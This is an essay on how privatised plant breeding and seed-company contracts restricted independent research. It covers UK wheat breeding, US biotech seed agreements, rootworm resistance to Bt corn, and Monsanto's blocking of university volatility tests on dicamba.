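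In 1987 the government looked for a buyer committed to plant breeding and research in Britain. In 1986 a minister had promised the Lords that the new owners would have to undertake not to sell their part of the site for commercial development. Builders began work on about 1,200 homes there in 2011. The breeding programme did not continue under the owner that followed Unilever, whatever assurances Unilever had given.

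### Reconnecting scientists and breeders

In the mid-1990s the government also considered privatising public laboratories. It reviewed 43, which employed more than 20,000 people, and a committee of scientists, industrialists and civil servants considered the 11 that worked on farming and plants. According to its confidential report, which Times Higher Education obtained, the committee found no benefit to science from privatising seven of them, including the John Innes Centre. It put the worst-case cost of redundancy payments and pension transfers at £260 million. Several of the teams reviewing individual laboratories feared that private owners would push research toward short-term work, though some saw advantages, such as the freedom to borrow.

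So plant science stayed public while wheat breeding was private, and for a long time the two had little connection. For *Twenty five years of private wheat breeding in the UK*, Galushko and Gray (2014) interviewed 16 experts in British wheat research and concluded that the transition had not been smooth. The government had only recently found policies and funding that let public scientists work with private breeders. An earlier version, *Privatization of Crop Breeding in the UK* (2013), calls private wheat breeding small and "arguably underfunded". These experts have reason to want more money for wheat research, but their account matches what Day had feared.

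Germplasm improvement, the middle step in breeding, was the weakest stage. A scientist told CPM (2020), a farming magazine, that bringing in a trait from an old or wild wheat can take 10 to 15 years, which companies cannot justify if the trait has modest commercial value. As a result, British breeders were only recombining a very narrow range of genes.

Public money gradually returned to this stage. The farming ministry sponsored networks linking researchers and breeders of wheat and other crops, and the research council for biology ran a club for crop improvement research. Research Professional News reports that the government pledged £160 million in its 2013 strategy for agricultural technology, though this was for farming innovation of all kinds. The research council then funded Designing Future Wheat, a five-year programme that began in 2017 and involved more than 25 research groups at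 eight institutes and universities.

These programmes have produced breeding material that companies use. Allen-Stevens describes breeders at the seed company RAGT crossing wheats from the John Innes Centre into Skyfall, a leading commercial variety. Scientists have also sequenced the genomes of 220 modern wheats and 827 old ones that A. E. Watkins, an early geneticist at the institute, collected from 32 countries. Griffiths (2025) presents the Watkins collection as a possible source of the diversity that modern wheat lacks. It is too early to expect much effect on farms, because varieties from crosses made in 2017 will arrive between about 2027 and 2032 if they take 10 to 15 years to develop.

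### Whether the sale slowed British wheat

Middleton, Shaw and Hellewell, in *Give us bread!*, written for the left-wing Morning Star, blame privatisation for Britain losing its world lead in wheat productivity and falling behind other countries. Progress has slowed. Hendron (2026), in *Britain can't afford to lose control of its wheat*, says yields have stalled for three decades. Hendron runs a crop biotechnology company that would benefit from a change in policy, but Griffiths, a public wheat scientist, also says the genetic gains from conventional breeding have declined.

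The timing counts against the sale as the original cause of the stall in yields. In Thirtle and colleagues' model, spending on breeding had no effect on farm yields for about 12 years. If the sale reduced useful research from 1987, it would have affected yields from about 1999, but they stopped rising around 1996. The new owner could have affected yields sooner by choosing different varieties to release, but varieties from the former institute still led the market in 1995.

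The public spending cuts fit the dates better, because they began several years earlier. Earl Ferrers told the Lords in 1987 that government funding for research on arable crops had fallen 40 percent after inflation in six years, and that scientific posts had halved. *Agricultural Productivity in the United Kingdom* adds that in the 1990s the government moved its remaining research money away from raising yields, expecting industry to pay for that work.

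Farmers also had less reason to aim for the highest possible yield. From 1992 European rules required them to leave some land uncropped, and European governments began to separate farm subsidies from the amount farmers produced. Lower support, changes in growing methods, and hot or dry summers can all hold down yields on farms even while breeders produce better varieties. Griffiths's evidence of declining genetic gains suggests that breeding is part of the problem but does not show how large a part.

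Wheat quality kept improving for at least part of the period. Edwards says in *Major advances have been made in wheat production* that British wheat met about 80 percent of millers' needs in 2012, up from 40 percent four decades earlier, although much of that progress came before the sale.

The sale more likely helped prolong the slowdown than started it. It split up the team that had moved new genes from the laboratory into wheat that breeders could use, and about 25 years passed before public funding properly reconnected laboratory research and breeding.

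## Seed contracts that prohibited research

The sale of the Plant Breeding Institute separated Britain's public scientists from the country's wheat breeders. American universities still had insect specialists and field plots for testing the crops farmers planted, but from the late 1990s engineered seed came with a contract that prohibited buyers from doing research on it.

### What a buyer agreed to

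Every bag of genetically modified seed sold in the United States and Canada carried a tag setting out a contract that buyers had to accept, which companies called a technology stewardship agreement. Resilience's *Companies put restrictions on research into GM crops* (2010) reports that the terms covered where farmers could grow the seed and which brands of weedkiller they could use. They also barred all research. Sappington, Ostlie and colleagues (2010) write in *Conducting public-sector research on commercialized transgenic seed* that public scientists could previously buy any seed, pesticide or machine on the market and test it without asking the maker. All nine were public scientists who wanted companies to drop the ban, but the companies did not dispute what the contract said.

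Scientists could not avoid the contract by asking farmers for seed. *Under wraps* (Waltz, 2009), an investigation for the journal *Nature Biotechnology*, found that buyers also promised not to give seed to anyone else for research. Chris DiFonzo, an insect scientist at Michigan State University, told the New York Times about keeping insect surveys out of engineered fields because a visit would have put the farmer in breach of contract. The article, *Crop scientists say biotechnology seed companies are thwarting research* (Pollack, 2009), also reported that Syngenta's contract specifically forbade comparing its seed with a rival's. A Syngenta sweet corn contract prohibits agronomic testing, the ordinary field trials that show how a crop performs.

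The companies' power came from their patents. Gurian-Sherman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, and a critic of the industry, argued in *No Seeds, No Independent Research* (2011) that American law lets the owner of a patented product decide who studies it and how. Noonan (2009), writing on a patent law site, thought the companies' legal position was less secure, because the Supreme Court had recently reaffirmed in *Quanta v. LG Electronics* that a patent holder's rights over an item end when the holder first sells it. But a university relying on that argument would probably have had to break the contract and defend a lawsuit.

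Because the contracts prohibited research, scientists had to ask the seed company for permission. They usually had to describe the experiment in detail, and some objected because a company that knew their hypothesis could start preparing its rebuttal. University lawyers then negotiated the terms. Talks tended to fail over publication, because public universities could not agree to keep results secret. The USDA's research service would let a company read a paper some days before publication but would not let it decide whether the paper was published. If an experiment turned up something unexpected, the scientist had to ask again before following it up.

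Studies comparing several companies' products were the hardest to carry out, because any company could withdraw. If a scientist wanted to compare corn from three companies over three years, and each company independently had a 90 percent chance of consenting each year, the chance of all three consenting would be about 73 percent in any one year and about 39 percent for all three years. Sappington and colleagues report that scientists hesitated to propose such work in federal grant applications because they could not promise to finish it.

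Elson Shields, an insect scientist at Cornell University, told Waltz that some colleagues gave up the research, some changed their experiments to suit the companies, and some bought the seed and broke the contract. Waltz could not establish how often companies refused requests, and a count of refusals would understate the effect because it would miss scientists who never asked.

### The statement to the EPA

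In February 2009 a group of corn insect specialists complained publicly to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates crops that make their own insecticide. The EPA had called two Scientific Advisory Panels for the same week. These panels are groups of outside experts who advise the agency on such crops in public meetings.

EPA's *FIFRA Scientific Advisory Panel (SAP) Open Meeting* (2009), the agenda for 23 to 25 February, covered a new Pioneer corn that resists rootworms, beetle larvae that eat corn roots. Farmers who grow Bt corn must plant a refuge of ordinary corn in part of the field. Insects survive there without exposure to the Bt toxin and mate with any resistant ones, which slows the spread of resistance. Pioneer wanted to shrink the refuge by mixing ordinary seed into the bag. A second EPA agenda with the same title, for 25 to 27 February, covered the data that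 companies must submit to register any such crop.

The scientists sent a statement to each panel, which explains why some accounts give 26 signatories and others 24. Twenty-six scientists in 16 states signed the statement to the Pioneer panel, and 24 scientists in 17 states signed the one to the data panel. If both counts are right, the shorter list includes at least one person who is not on the longer one, because 24 of the same 26 people could not have come from more states. Sappington and colleagues confirm the two submissions but do not explain why the signatories differed.

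In both versions, the scientists complained that because the contracts banned research without company approval, "no truly independent research can be legally conducted on many critical questions", and the EPA's panels received too little data from public scientists. The 24 scientists also asked the EPA to make companies remove the ban and allow public scientists to study the seed.

The signatories withheld their names from the public record because nearly all needed the companies' cooperation to do their work. "People are afraid of being blacklisted," Shields told Pollack. Shields and Ken Ostlie of the University of Minnesota let the newspaper name them. Most of the group worked at land-grant universities and did not oppose engineered crops, so the companies could not easily dismiss them as campaigners. They wanted to advise farmers on how to grow the crops and to check the data that companies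 gave regulators.

Christian Krupke of Purdue University, who chaired the committee that drafted the statement, said that too few people had critically examined Pioneer's refuge plan because outside scientists could not study it. Pioneer replied that it had prepared its data with universities in Illinois, Iowa and Nebraska. Both claims can be true, because Pioneer had chosen those universities and agreed on the work with them.

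An EPA spokesman said that the government required only measures to manage insect resistance, and that the companies had added every other restriction. A few months later, Scientific American's editorial *Do Seed Companies Control GM Crop Research?* (2009) took up the scientists' request, urging the EPA to approve new seeds only if independent researchers had unrestricted access to products on the market.

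### Comparisons, sugar beets and lady beetles

Waltz's investigation gives the most detailed account of how companies used their control. Ostlie wanted to test how well insect-resistant corn from Syngenta, Monsanto and Pioneer, all already on sale, withstood Minnesota's rootworms. The three companies allowed the trial in 2007, but Syngenta withdrew before the 2008 season and the work stopped. Ostlie told Pollack that Syngenta had decided the study was not in its interest.

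Syngenta told Waltz that in late 2007 it had decided to stay out of all comparison studies because its products contained parts licensed from other companies, and it had agreed with those companies not to compare their products. If so, Syngenta may not have been reacting to Ostlie's results. Farmers still lost the comparison, and they could not have known that agreements between seed companies were the reason.

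Farmers first bought engineered sugar beet seed in 2008, and scientists at the University of Minnesota and North Dakota State University wanted to run their usual trials of a new crop. Mark Boetel, an insect scientist at North Dakota State, planned to test how the beets responded to an insecticide. According to Beverly Durgan, a dean at Minnesota, Monsanto insisted on approving every publication and the universities refused. Neither university did any research on the beets that season, when farmers first needed advice about them. A Monsanto spokesperson said that litigation over the beets had forced the company to manage research agreements more carefully. The two sides reached a compromise for 2009.

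Waltz's most serious case concerned lady beetles, which eat crop pests. In 2001 Pioneer was developing corn with a two-part rootworm toxin, Cry34Ab1/Cry35Ab1, and asked university laboratories to check whether it harmed a lady beetle. Nearly all the beetles that ate the corn died after the eighth day of their life cycle. A scientist connected with the project said anonymously that Pioneer forbade the laboratories to publicise the result in any way. The laboratories had signed a research agreement that let Pioneer block publication. No seed contract was involved, because the corn was not yet on sale.

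Two years later, regulators approved a Pioneer corn with the same toxin. The company had given the EPA two lady beetle studies, and neither showed harm. In one, the beetles ate purified toxin only until the seventh day, and the beetles in the university tests had begun dying on the eighth. In the other, Pioneer followed the beetles through their whole life cycle but fed them a powder that was half prey and half pollen. Jim Register, a Pioneer scientist, told Waltz that the commercial corn made the same toxin but carried the key genes at a different place in the genome.

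Register's explanation could account for the different results. Where a gene lands affects how much protein a plant makes, so the corn in the university tests may have been more toxic than the corn farmers bought. But a study that stops on the seventh day can't detect deaths that start on the eighth, and beetles on a mixed diet may have eaten less toxin. Repeating the university test with the commercial corn would have answered much of the question, but Pioneer refused to allow it. The anonymous scientist also said that the EPA knew about the university results and chose not to act. Waltz's article includes no response from the EPA, so the scientist is the only source for that claim.

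Companies could also prevent research by not supplying seed. In 2002 the plant geneticist Paul Gepts, of the University of California, Davis, tried to find out whether engineered corn had reached Mexican households, and asked three companies for samples to compare. Monsanto suggested a powder from Europe that did not suit the experiment. Pioneer replied that it had no appropriate material, and Syngenta suggested working with the Mexican government.

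Bruce Tabashnik, an insect scientist at the University of Arizona, did not need seed because he was working from a report that Dow and Pioneer had filed with the EPA. The report, which he obtained through a freedom of information request, described a moth whose caterpillars had become resistant to the companies' Bt corn in Puerto Rico. He encouraged a Dow employee to publish the findings, saying that others would cite them otherwise. The employee threatened legal action if Tabashnik cited the findings, even though the government had released the report.

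### The companies' reasons

The companies said they needed to protect their property. The industry estimated that developing an engineered crop cost up to $100 million, and a competitor with a bag of seed could try to breed from it or analyse its genes. Sappington and colleagues accepted that companies had to guard against this. But yield trials and counts of surviving rootworms do not reveal how to copy a trait, so the argument supports banning breeding and genetic analysis, but not all research.

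Liability was a better argument for restricting research on seed that was not yet on sale than on seed already for sale. A company could be liable if something went wrong with an unapproved crop, even in a university's field. It also had to keep crops that other countries had not approved out of grain exports. Neither problem gets much worse when a scientist plants a few more rows of corn that farmers already grow on millions of acres.

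Companies also cited government regulation. William Niebur, who ran crop research at Pioneer's owner, DuPont, told Pollack that companies had to police their crops strictly to protect their relationship with regulators. The EPA replied that it had asked only for measures against insect resistance, which weakened this defence. Companies did have to report any harmful effects of products on sale, but that gave them a reason to want to know about studies, not to veto them.

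The last reason was the quality of the studies. Rick Goodman, a food scientist at the University of Nebraska who had worked for Monsanto, told Waltz that companies might refuse seed for a badly planned study because they feared a false result that made their product look bad. Groups opposed to engineered crops publicised every negative finding, so a weak study could do damage. But a weak study could just as easily miss a real fault, and a company has no commercial reason to refuse seed for a study that does. Journals and other scientists are better placed to judge quality, since they can criticise a study whatever its result.

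Eric Sachs, Monsanto's head of scientific affairs, said that some scientists thought the complaint was greatly exaggerated, and he objected to any suggestion that products on sale might be unsafe for lack of testing. The companies also paid for many university studies, and Blair Siegfried of the University of Nebraska thought there would be much less data without them. GMWatch's *Letting science do its job*, a repost of trade press articles from October 2009, reports that Syngenta, Monsanto and Pioneer all claimed to encourage comparative research. That claim was hard to reconcile with the ban. Steve Sodeman, a Minnesota corn grower and crop consultant, told the trade press that the companies' right to refuse raised a question about the credibility of the research.

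### Who could advise the EPA

The contracts also reduced the number of experts the EPA could consult. Scientists who wanted to study engineered corn had to sign agreements with the companies or accept seed from them. Sappington and colleagues report that the EPA then disqualified many of these scientists from its advisory panels because it considered them tied to industry.

An insect specialist who signed a company's research agreement could collect data on Bt corn but might not be able to advise the EPA about it. Specialists who refused to sign could serve on an EPA panel, but they had no experiments of their own. The EPA's rule makes sense for scientists who choose to consult for a company, but here it also excluded people who had signed only because they had no other legal way to study the crop. Sappington and colleagues do not say how many scientists the EPA turned away.

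### The trade association's principles

The press coverage surprised the companies. In late June 2009 the American Seed Trade Association invited company representatives and corn insect scientists to a meeting in Ames, Iowa, where the two groups drafted a set of principles. The association's executive committee and the Biotechnology Industry Organization's food and agriculture board approved the principles in September.

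The opening clause limits the principles to public-sector researchers and to seed already on sale. Under the principles, these researchers should be able to study the seed independently in laboratories, greenhouses and fields to understand the technology, teach, advise farmers and make sure people use it safely and effectively. The principles then list the kinds of research that companies should allow.

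| Research that companies should allow | What a scientist could do |
|---|---|
| Agronomic and yield comparisons | Grow rival varieties side by side and publish the yields |
| Tests of composition, such as oil content | Measure what the harvested grain contains |
| Studies of end uses, such as animal feeding | Feed the grain to livestock and record the results |
| Comparative efficacy studies | Test which Bt corn best controls local rootworms, as Ostlie tried to |
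| Effects of the trait on pest biology and pest management, including resistance | Study how insects survive the toxin and adapt to it |
| Effects of the trait on the environment | Test whether the crop harms insects that are not pests, such as lady beetles |

The principles leave out breeding with the plants, working out the genetic makeup of patented traits, and research on modifying or improving those traits. All three exclusions fit the argument about property. The principles also leave out developing methods for detecting patented traits and using non-commercial detection methods. Those exclusions are harder to justify, because someone who wants to trace engineered genes in other people's crops, as Gepts did, needs a reliable way to find them. The list also does not mention measuring how much toxin different parts of the plant make as it ages, although Sappington and colleagues named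 this as one of the studies companies most often obstructed.

Another clause lets each company set its own terms for research access. American competition law prevented the trade association from imposing one set of terms on everyone. Sappington and colleagues saw a risk that a single company could stay out and prevent any comparison of all the products on the market. Gurian-Sherman, in GMWatch's *GM firms haven't relaxed their control over independent research*, called the result essentially the status quo and pointed out that the list contained nothing on risks to human health.

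The scientists would have preferred to remove the ban from the seed contract, but the companies refused, citing "competitiveness in the marketplace". Instead they offered blanket research agreements, multiyear licences that let all scientists at an institution study a company's seed without asking each time. These agreements override the research ban only for the people they cover, so farmers and scientists elsewhere remain bound by the original contract.

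Because the companies refused to remove the ban on research, scientists still needed permission to study the seed. Without the ban, anyone could have studied it unless a company showed that its property was at stake. Under blanket agreements, a university's lawyers first had to reach terms with each company, so a scientist at a university without such an agreement was no better off than before.

The companies soon disagreed about what their principles meant. Two large ones told scientists informally that the wording allowed them to breed colonies of resistant insects, and two others said it did not. Scientists use such colonies to learn how insects inherit resistance and whether resistance to one toxin protects them against another. This research became urgent after rootworms overcame Bt corn in farmers' fields.

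### How well the agreements have worked

In August 2010 Monsanto and the USDA's research service completed a licence for the service's scientists. GMWatch, which campaigns against engineered crops, summarised a *Nature Biotechnology* report on the deal in *New freedom to research GM seeds?* (2010). According to this summary, the scientists could now study Monsanto's commercial seeds without asking permission for each project. Organic Seed Alliance's *Is a New Agreement Between USDA and Biotech Progress?* (2010) welcomed the deal with reservations. The licence allowed research on the varieties' performance and environmental effects, but not breeding.

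In 2009 Monsanto, Syngenta, Pioneer and Dow each told Waltz that multiyear agreements they had already signed with major universities covered most agronomic research. Few scientists knew about these agreements, and it was unclear exactly what they covered. A group at Penn State drew up a list of experiments so it could ask the companies which ones were covered.

Critics doubted that much would change. In an article by the journalist Bruce Stutz, which Resilience reposted in May 2010, Gurian-Sherman warned that companies might supply seed to scientists they liked and keep refusing others, while the public assumed that research was open to all. In the February 2011 article, he still wrote that companies often refused to provide seed, and he did not acknowledge the principles.

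In 2013 Shields gave a more favourable account, telling Grist, an environmental magazine, that the system was "working fine" for scientists at the major agricultural universities that had reached agreements with the companies. Shields had helped to lead the complaint and had no obvious reason to flatter the companies. By 2013 Monsanto had an agreement covering every university in the United States. Shields said that the company interacted better with public scientists than any other, and that researchers could have used its seed before 2009 but had not understood the legal language.

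So ignorance of the agreements was part of the problem in 2009, but it does not explain the cases that Waltz investigated. Minnesota's scientists negotiated with Monsanto over sugar beets, and Ostlie had Syngenta's permission until the company withdrew it. The 2009 complaint also predates the later agreements. The NESS (2013), a sceptics' site, criticised people for recirculating Scientific American's editorial as if it described current conditions.

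Companies still chose which universities to cover. Shields did not know how they decided, but thought a company might leave out a university because it disliked the work of a scientist there. Andrew LaVigne, president of the seed trade association, said each agreement took lawyers a lot of time, and some smaller companies did not have enough lawyers to deal with every university. When Grist asked why companies did not publish the rules and pursue anyone who broke them, LaVigne replied that they had decided otherwise.

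Researchers still needed a company's consent to study seed that was not yet on sale. Sappington and colleagues had not asked for this to change, because public scientists were used to keeping secrets about products in development. The principles would therefore not have let the laboratories publish their first lady beetle results, but they would have supported the later request to repeat the test once the corn was on sale. Bill Freese of the Center for Food Safety, a group critical of engineered crops, thought independent studies mattered most before approval, because getting a crop off the market afterwards was almost impossible.

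Current contracts still contain these bans. Vermont Law and Graduate School's *Seeds for Rent* (2025), a guide for farmers, has a section headed "Growers Cannot Use Seeds for Research Purposes". Syngenta still requires growers to sign a stewardship agreement. Under Texas A&M AgriLife's *FY 2026 Crop Performance Testing Agreement*, companies supply corn for the university's variety trials, and the university may use that seed "for no other research purpose". Its scientists therefore cannot use the trial seed to investigate something odd they notice in the plots, though a blanket agreement might let them do more with seed from another source.

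Legal uncertainty has also persisted in the government's own laboratories. USDA (2023) reported that companies increasingly sold varieties only under licences that restricted research and breeding, even where the law on plant variety protection would have allowed both. USDA (2024) then issued guidance to its own scientists on growing and observing patented varieties. It affirmed that they could share their results with farmers and other researchers, and asked them to consult its lawyers before abandoning a project if they were unsure whether a patent covered their work. It apparently did so because some scientists were giving up work that they could legally have done.

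Blanket agreements gave scientists the right to test a company's corn but did not fund the tests. By 2013 Shields was more worried about the decline in public funding than about permission, because researchers increasingly had to find private sponsors, who preferred safe projects.

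## Rootworm resistance and dicamba drift, two failures found after sale

Six years after Bt corn against rootworm went on sale, Iowa farmers began reporting that rootworms were surviving it. Soybeans began to curl on neighbouring farms soon after farmers started spraying a new form of the weedkiller dicamba. In both cases growers noticed the damage and university scientists investigated it. Before the new dicamba went on sale, weed scientists had asked Monsanto to let them run the most important test on it, and Monsanto had refused.

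### Refuges and the dose of toxin

The western corn rootworm costs American agriculture more than $1 billion a year. Farmers could first buy Bt corn against it in 2003, when the EPA registered Monsanto's corn that makes the toxin Cry3Bb1. By 2009, more than 45 percent of the American corn crop made a toxin against rootworm (Gassmann, Petzold-Maxwell and colleagues, 2011, *Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm*).

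In a large insect population, a few individuals usually carry a version of a gene that helps them survive a toxin. Each insect has two copies of the gene. An insect with two resistant copies survives on Bt corn, while one with a single resistant copy may survive, depending on how much toxin the plant makes. The rare survivors almost always mate with insects from the refuge of ordinary corn, and nearly all of those insects have no resistant copies. Their offspring have one resistant copy each, and a high enough dose of toxin kills them the next season.

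A low dose undermines this plan. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 copies of the gene in a field is resistant, a fifth of the corn is refuge, and the insects mate at random. Insects with one resistant copy then outnumber those with two by about 2,000 to 1. In this example, all insects in the refuge live, and Bt corn kills every insect with no resistant copy. If Bt corn also kills every insect with one copy, the resistant share of gene copies barely rises in the next generation, to 1.004 in 1,000. If half of the one-copy insects survive, the share triples to about 3 in 1,000. With the same survival and a refuge of only 5 percent, it rises to about 10 in 1,000.

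A high dose kills more than 99.99 percent of susceptible insects. No Bt corn sold against rootworm reached that level, and only about half of the Bt corn in the Midwest met the EPA's rules on refuge size and position. In 2008 Meihls and colleagues reported that rootworms in a greenhouse became better at surviving Cry3Bb1 corn within three generations, and that inheriting resistance from one parent gave some protection. Rootworms have one generation a year, so the result suggested that the corn might fail after about three seasons in the same field.

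### Beetles from nine Iowa fields

In 2009 farmers told Iowa State University's extension service, which advises growers, that rootworm damage had left their Bt corn bent or leaning. Gassmann, an insect scientist at the university, and colleagues collected rootworm beetles from four problem fields, one of them on a university research farm. They also sampled five control fields where nobody had reported unexpected damage to Bt corn.

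The beetles laid eggs in the laboratory, and the researchers kept the eggs cold for at least five months to imitate winter. They put the newly hatched larvae on potted corn plants, half on Bt corn and half on nearly identical corn without the toxin, and counted the survivors 17 days later. They adjusted survival on the Bt corn for survival on the ordinary corn to exclude deaths unrelated to the toxin.

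By this measure, 52 percent of larvae from the problem fields survived Cry3Bb1, compared with 17 percent from the control fields. Survival ranged from 40 to 61 percent across the problem fields and from 6 to 32 percent across the control fields. On corn with a different toxin, Cry34/35Ab1, survival averaged 11 percent for both groups, so the insects from the problem fields were not simply hardier.

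All four problem fields had grown Cry3Bb1 corn for at least three years in a row. The more years a field had grown it, the better its rootworms survived (correlation of 0.83). The control field with the highest rootworm survival had grown the corn for four years without visible damage, so resistance may have been building there before the farmer could see it.

Because the researchers did not choose their nine fields at random, they could establish that resistance existed in Iowa, but not how common it was. In December 2011, Hodgson and Gassmann told farmers in *First Iowa Confirmation of Resistance to Bt Corn by Western Corn Rootworm* that the number of resistant fields was still small, and that growers had reported similar damage in Illinois, Minnesota, Nebraska and South Dakota.

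### Seed and money for the rootworm studies

The USDA's grant programme for biotechnology risks and Iowa State's agriculture college paid for the 2011 study. Gassmann had received money from five seed and chemical companies for other work, and had filed a provisional patent on the testing method.

Gassmann and colleagues did not say in their 2011 paper how they had obtained their seed, which was sold under Monsanto and Dow brands. In the follow-up study they thanked Dow, Monsanto and Syngenta for providing seed. They credited neither the seed trade's 2009 principles nor a blanket research agreement, so there is no good evidence that the new access rules made the discovery possible. Farmers' complaints clearly did help make it possible. Chris DiFonzo had avoided surveying engineered fields in Michigan, but in Iowa farmers asked the university for help.

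The follow-up study, *Field-evolved resistance by western corn rootworm to multiple Bacillus thuringiensis toxins* (Gassmann, Petzold-Maxwell and colleagues, 2014), reported 15 Iowa fields in 2011 where rootworms had destroyed more than one full ring of roots per plant on average, up from seven in 2010 and three in 2009. Losing one ring cuts yield by about 17 percent. The count may have risen partly because farmers looked harder for damage.

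This time the researchers compared insects collected in 2011 from nine damaged fields with eight populations that the USDA had brought into its laboratory before 2003, when no rootworm had been exposed to the toxin in a farmer's field. The insects from the damaged fields survived about as well on Cry3Bb1 corn as on ordinary corn. They also survived on Syngenta's corn, which makes a related toxin called mCry3A, and populations that resisted one toxin tended to resist the other. So farmers who relied on Monsanto's corn could make Syngenta's less effective as well.

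USDA grants supported the follow-up too, though Gassmann declared funding from Monsanto related to the project. The researchers still published results that were bad for Monsanto and Syngenta, but the companies could have refused to provide the money or the free seed.

### The response from Monsanto and the EPA

Twenty-two corn insect specialists wrote to the EPA on 5 March 2012. According to GBH, a public broadcaster in Boston, they included most of the researchers outside companies who were studying rootworm resistance. The specialists asked the agency to act "with a sense of some urgency". They also wanted companies to stop routinely putting rootworm toxins into their best hybrids, because this left farmers who wanted high yields with few other options, even where rootworms were not a serious problem.

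Monsanto had still not accepted the Iowa findings that month, according to MPR News' *Experts urge EPA action on threats to corn crops* (2012). The newspaper Dawn reported that a company spokeswoman said rootworm inquiries in 2011 had come from less than 0.2 percent of the acres planted with its rootworm corn. That figure doesn't address the scientists' concern, because it is based on complaints and misses fields where farmers noticed nothing, and resistance usually starts in a few places before it spreads.

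The two sides also disagreed about refuges. Companies had begun selling corn with two rootworm toxins, and the EPA let farmers plant as little as 5 percent of their corn as refuge alongside it. An insect that resists one toxin should die from the other. But where rootworms already resisted Cry3Bb1, the corn relied almost entirely on the second toxin, and a 5 percent refuge was too small. Fred Gould of North Carolina State University and Bruce Tabashnik of the University of Arizona wanted the EPA to require much larger refuges. Patrick Porter of Texas A&M University, who coordinated drafting the letter, replied that there was not enough ordinary seed that year to plant them.

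EPA scientists reviewed the evidence on Cry3Bb1 in October 2012, and the agency published the review in January 2013, according to AgroPages' *US EPA reviews on corn rootworm resistance to Cry3Bb1* (2013). In 2015, six years after the Iowa farmers' complaints and 12 years after the corn went on sale, EPA was still taking comments on a proposed framework for managing rootworm resistance, which included better tests for detecting it. Gassmann had found suspected problem fields for the second toxin, Cry34/35Ab1, in Iowa by 2012, according to minutes of a meeting of corn insect specialists in the NIMSS research database.

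Before 2003, independent researchers could have measured the low dose and run the greenhouse experiment that was not published until 2008. They could not have shown which fields would fail first, because that depended on how often farmers planted the same corn and whether they planted refuges. Ken Ostlie's abandoned trial in Minnesota might have caught resistance early if resistant rootworms had already reached the plots. But by 2009 regulators and scientists had good reason to expect resistance, and the larger failure was that nobody changed the rules until farmers' corn had lost roots and yield.

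### What Monsanto let universities test

Farmers have used dicamba since the 1960s to kill broadleaf weeds, usually before planting because it also kills soybeans and cotton. Monsanto engineered both crops to tolerate it so that farmers could spray it over growing crops and kill weeds that had become resistant to glyphosate.

Dicamba is volatile, meaning it can evaporate from leaves and soil after spraying. The vapour can then reach fields that nobody sprayed, especially in hot weather. Farmers can reduce physical drift, in which wind carries droplets away from the sprayer, by choosing a calm day and the right nozzle, but they have much less control over vapour. Monsanto and the German chemical company BASF developed less volatile versions, called XtendiMax and Engenia respectively.

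Before the EPA approved XtendiMax, Monsanto gave samples to university weed scientists under contracts that forbade volatility testing. Jason Norsworthy of the University of Arkansas, Kevin Bradley of the University of Missouri and Aaron Hager of the University of Illinois described the ban in Reuters' *How Herbicide Dicamba Was Approved Without Independent Testing* (2017). They said they were not authorised to share the contracts with Reuters, but Monsanto confirmed that it had prevented the tests. Norsworthy said XtendiMax was the first herbicide he knew of to reach the market with such strict limits on testing. BASF let him test Engenia for volatility, and he found it less volatile than earlier versions of dicamba.

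The seed trade's 2009 principles could not have helped, because they covered only seed already on sale, and XtendiMax was an unapproved chemical.

Scott Partridge, a Monsanto vice president, gave two reasons for the ban. He said the tests were unnecessary because XtendiMax was less volatile than an earlier dicamba that researchers had found safe to use, and that meaningful data would have taken too long to collect when farmers needed the product. In 2016 Boyd Carey, a Monsanto agronomist, had told Arkansas regulators that the company banned the tests because it feared university results might jeopardise federal approval, according to a state legislative summary of his testimony.

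Internal emails that became public when Bader Farms, Missouri's largest peach grower, sued Monsanto and BASF over damage to its orchards support Carey's account. The Midwest Center for Investigative Reporting's *Dicamba on trial* describes a February 2015 email from Tina Bhakta, who was responsible for XtendiMax's EPA registration. She wrote that Monsanto would "pull back" on testing so that dicamba would have a "clean slate". She had already vetoed a request from Monsanto researchers to use the herbicide in seed trials. When Monsanto told Norsworthy it would struggle to produce enough for his tests, an employee of 35 years forwarded the message to a colleague and called the excuse "bullshit".

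Bhakta testified that she knew of no shortage. She said the company had worried about tests that did not follow good laboratory practice, the formal standard its own studies met. This is a fair reason to give such tests less weight, but it does not explain the ban, because regulators could have judged the quality of a university's study themselves. Monsanto's own evidence on volatility was thin. The company sent the EPA two volatility field studies, one on 9.6 acres of cotton in Texas and the other on 3.4 acres of bare ground in Georgia, and neither covered soybeans.

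In *Bader Farms, Inc. v. Monsanto Company* (2022), Judge Benton quoted the trial court's finding that Monsanto "consciously blocked testing for volatility to avoid evidence of off-target movement". The trial court also found that the company had denied academics' requests to test for volatility. The appeals court upheld the jury's finding that the companies were liable, which makes this stronger evidence about the testing than a journalist's account of a dispute.

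### The 2017 season

Monsanto sold the engineered cotton seed in 2015 and the soybean seed in 2016, before the EPA had approved a less volatile dicamba for use on them. It warned on the cotton seed bags that spraying dicamba on the growing crop was illegal. Some farmers sprayed older, more volatile dicamba products anyway, and by July 2016 farmers in one corner of Missouri had filed 115 complaints of drift. The seed contract that barred research also gave Monsanto a way to stop the illegal spraying, but the trial court found that the company "chose not to enforce its grower license."

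In November 2016, after reviewing company data, the EPA approved XtendiMax for two years instead of the usual 20. Monsanto then sought approval from the states where it planned to sell the product. Arkansas asked for extra volatility tests, but Monsanto refused, saying there was no time, so Arkansas blocked XtendiMax and approved Engenia, which Norsworthy had tested. The other 33 states approved both products.

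In 2017 farmers planted dicamba-tolerant crops on 26 million acres. Drift complaints came in from Mississippi to Minnesota, and Arkansas banned dicamba in July. GBH's *Monsanto and the Weed Scientists* (2017) reports Bradley's estimate that at least 3.1 million acres of crops had shown some injury. He later raised his estimate to 3.6 million acres of soybeans, or about one damaged acre for every seven planted with tolerant crops. Injured leaves do not always mean a smaller harvest, so the lost yield was probably less than the acreage suggests.

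Monsanto blamed the people doing the spraying. Partridge said the company had investigated more than a thousand cases and that the sprayer had not followed the label in 88 percent of them. The mistakes included spraying too close to other fields, using the wrong nozzles and failing to clean equipment. The company also said it had run extensive tests of its own. According to a summary by Heartland Health Research Alliance, Monsanto claimed that the new formulation cut volatility by 90 percent.

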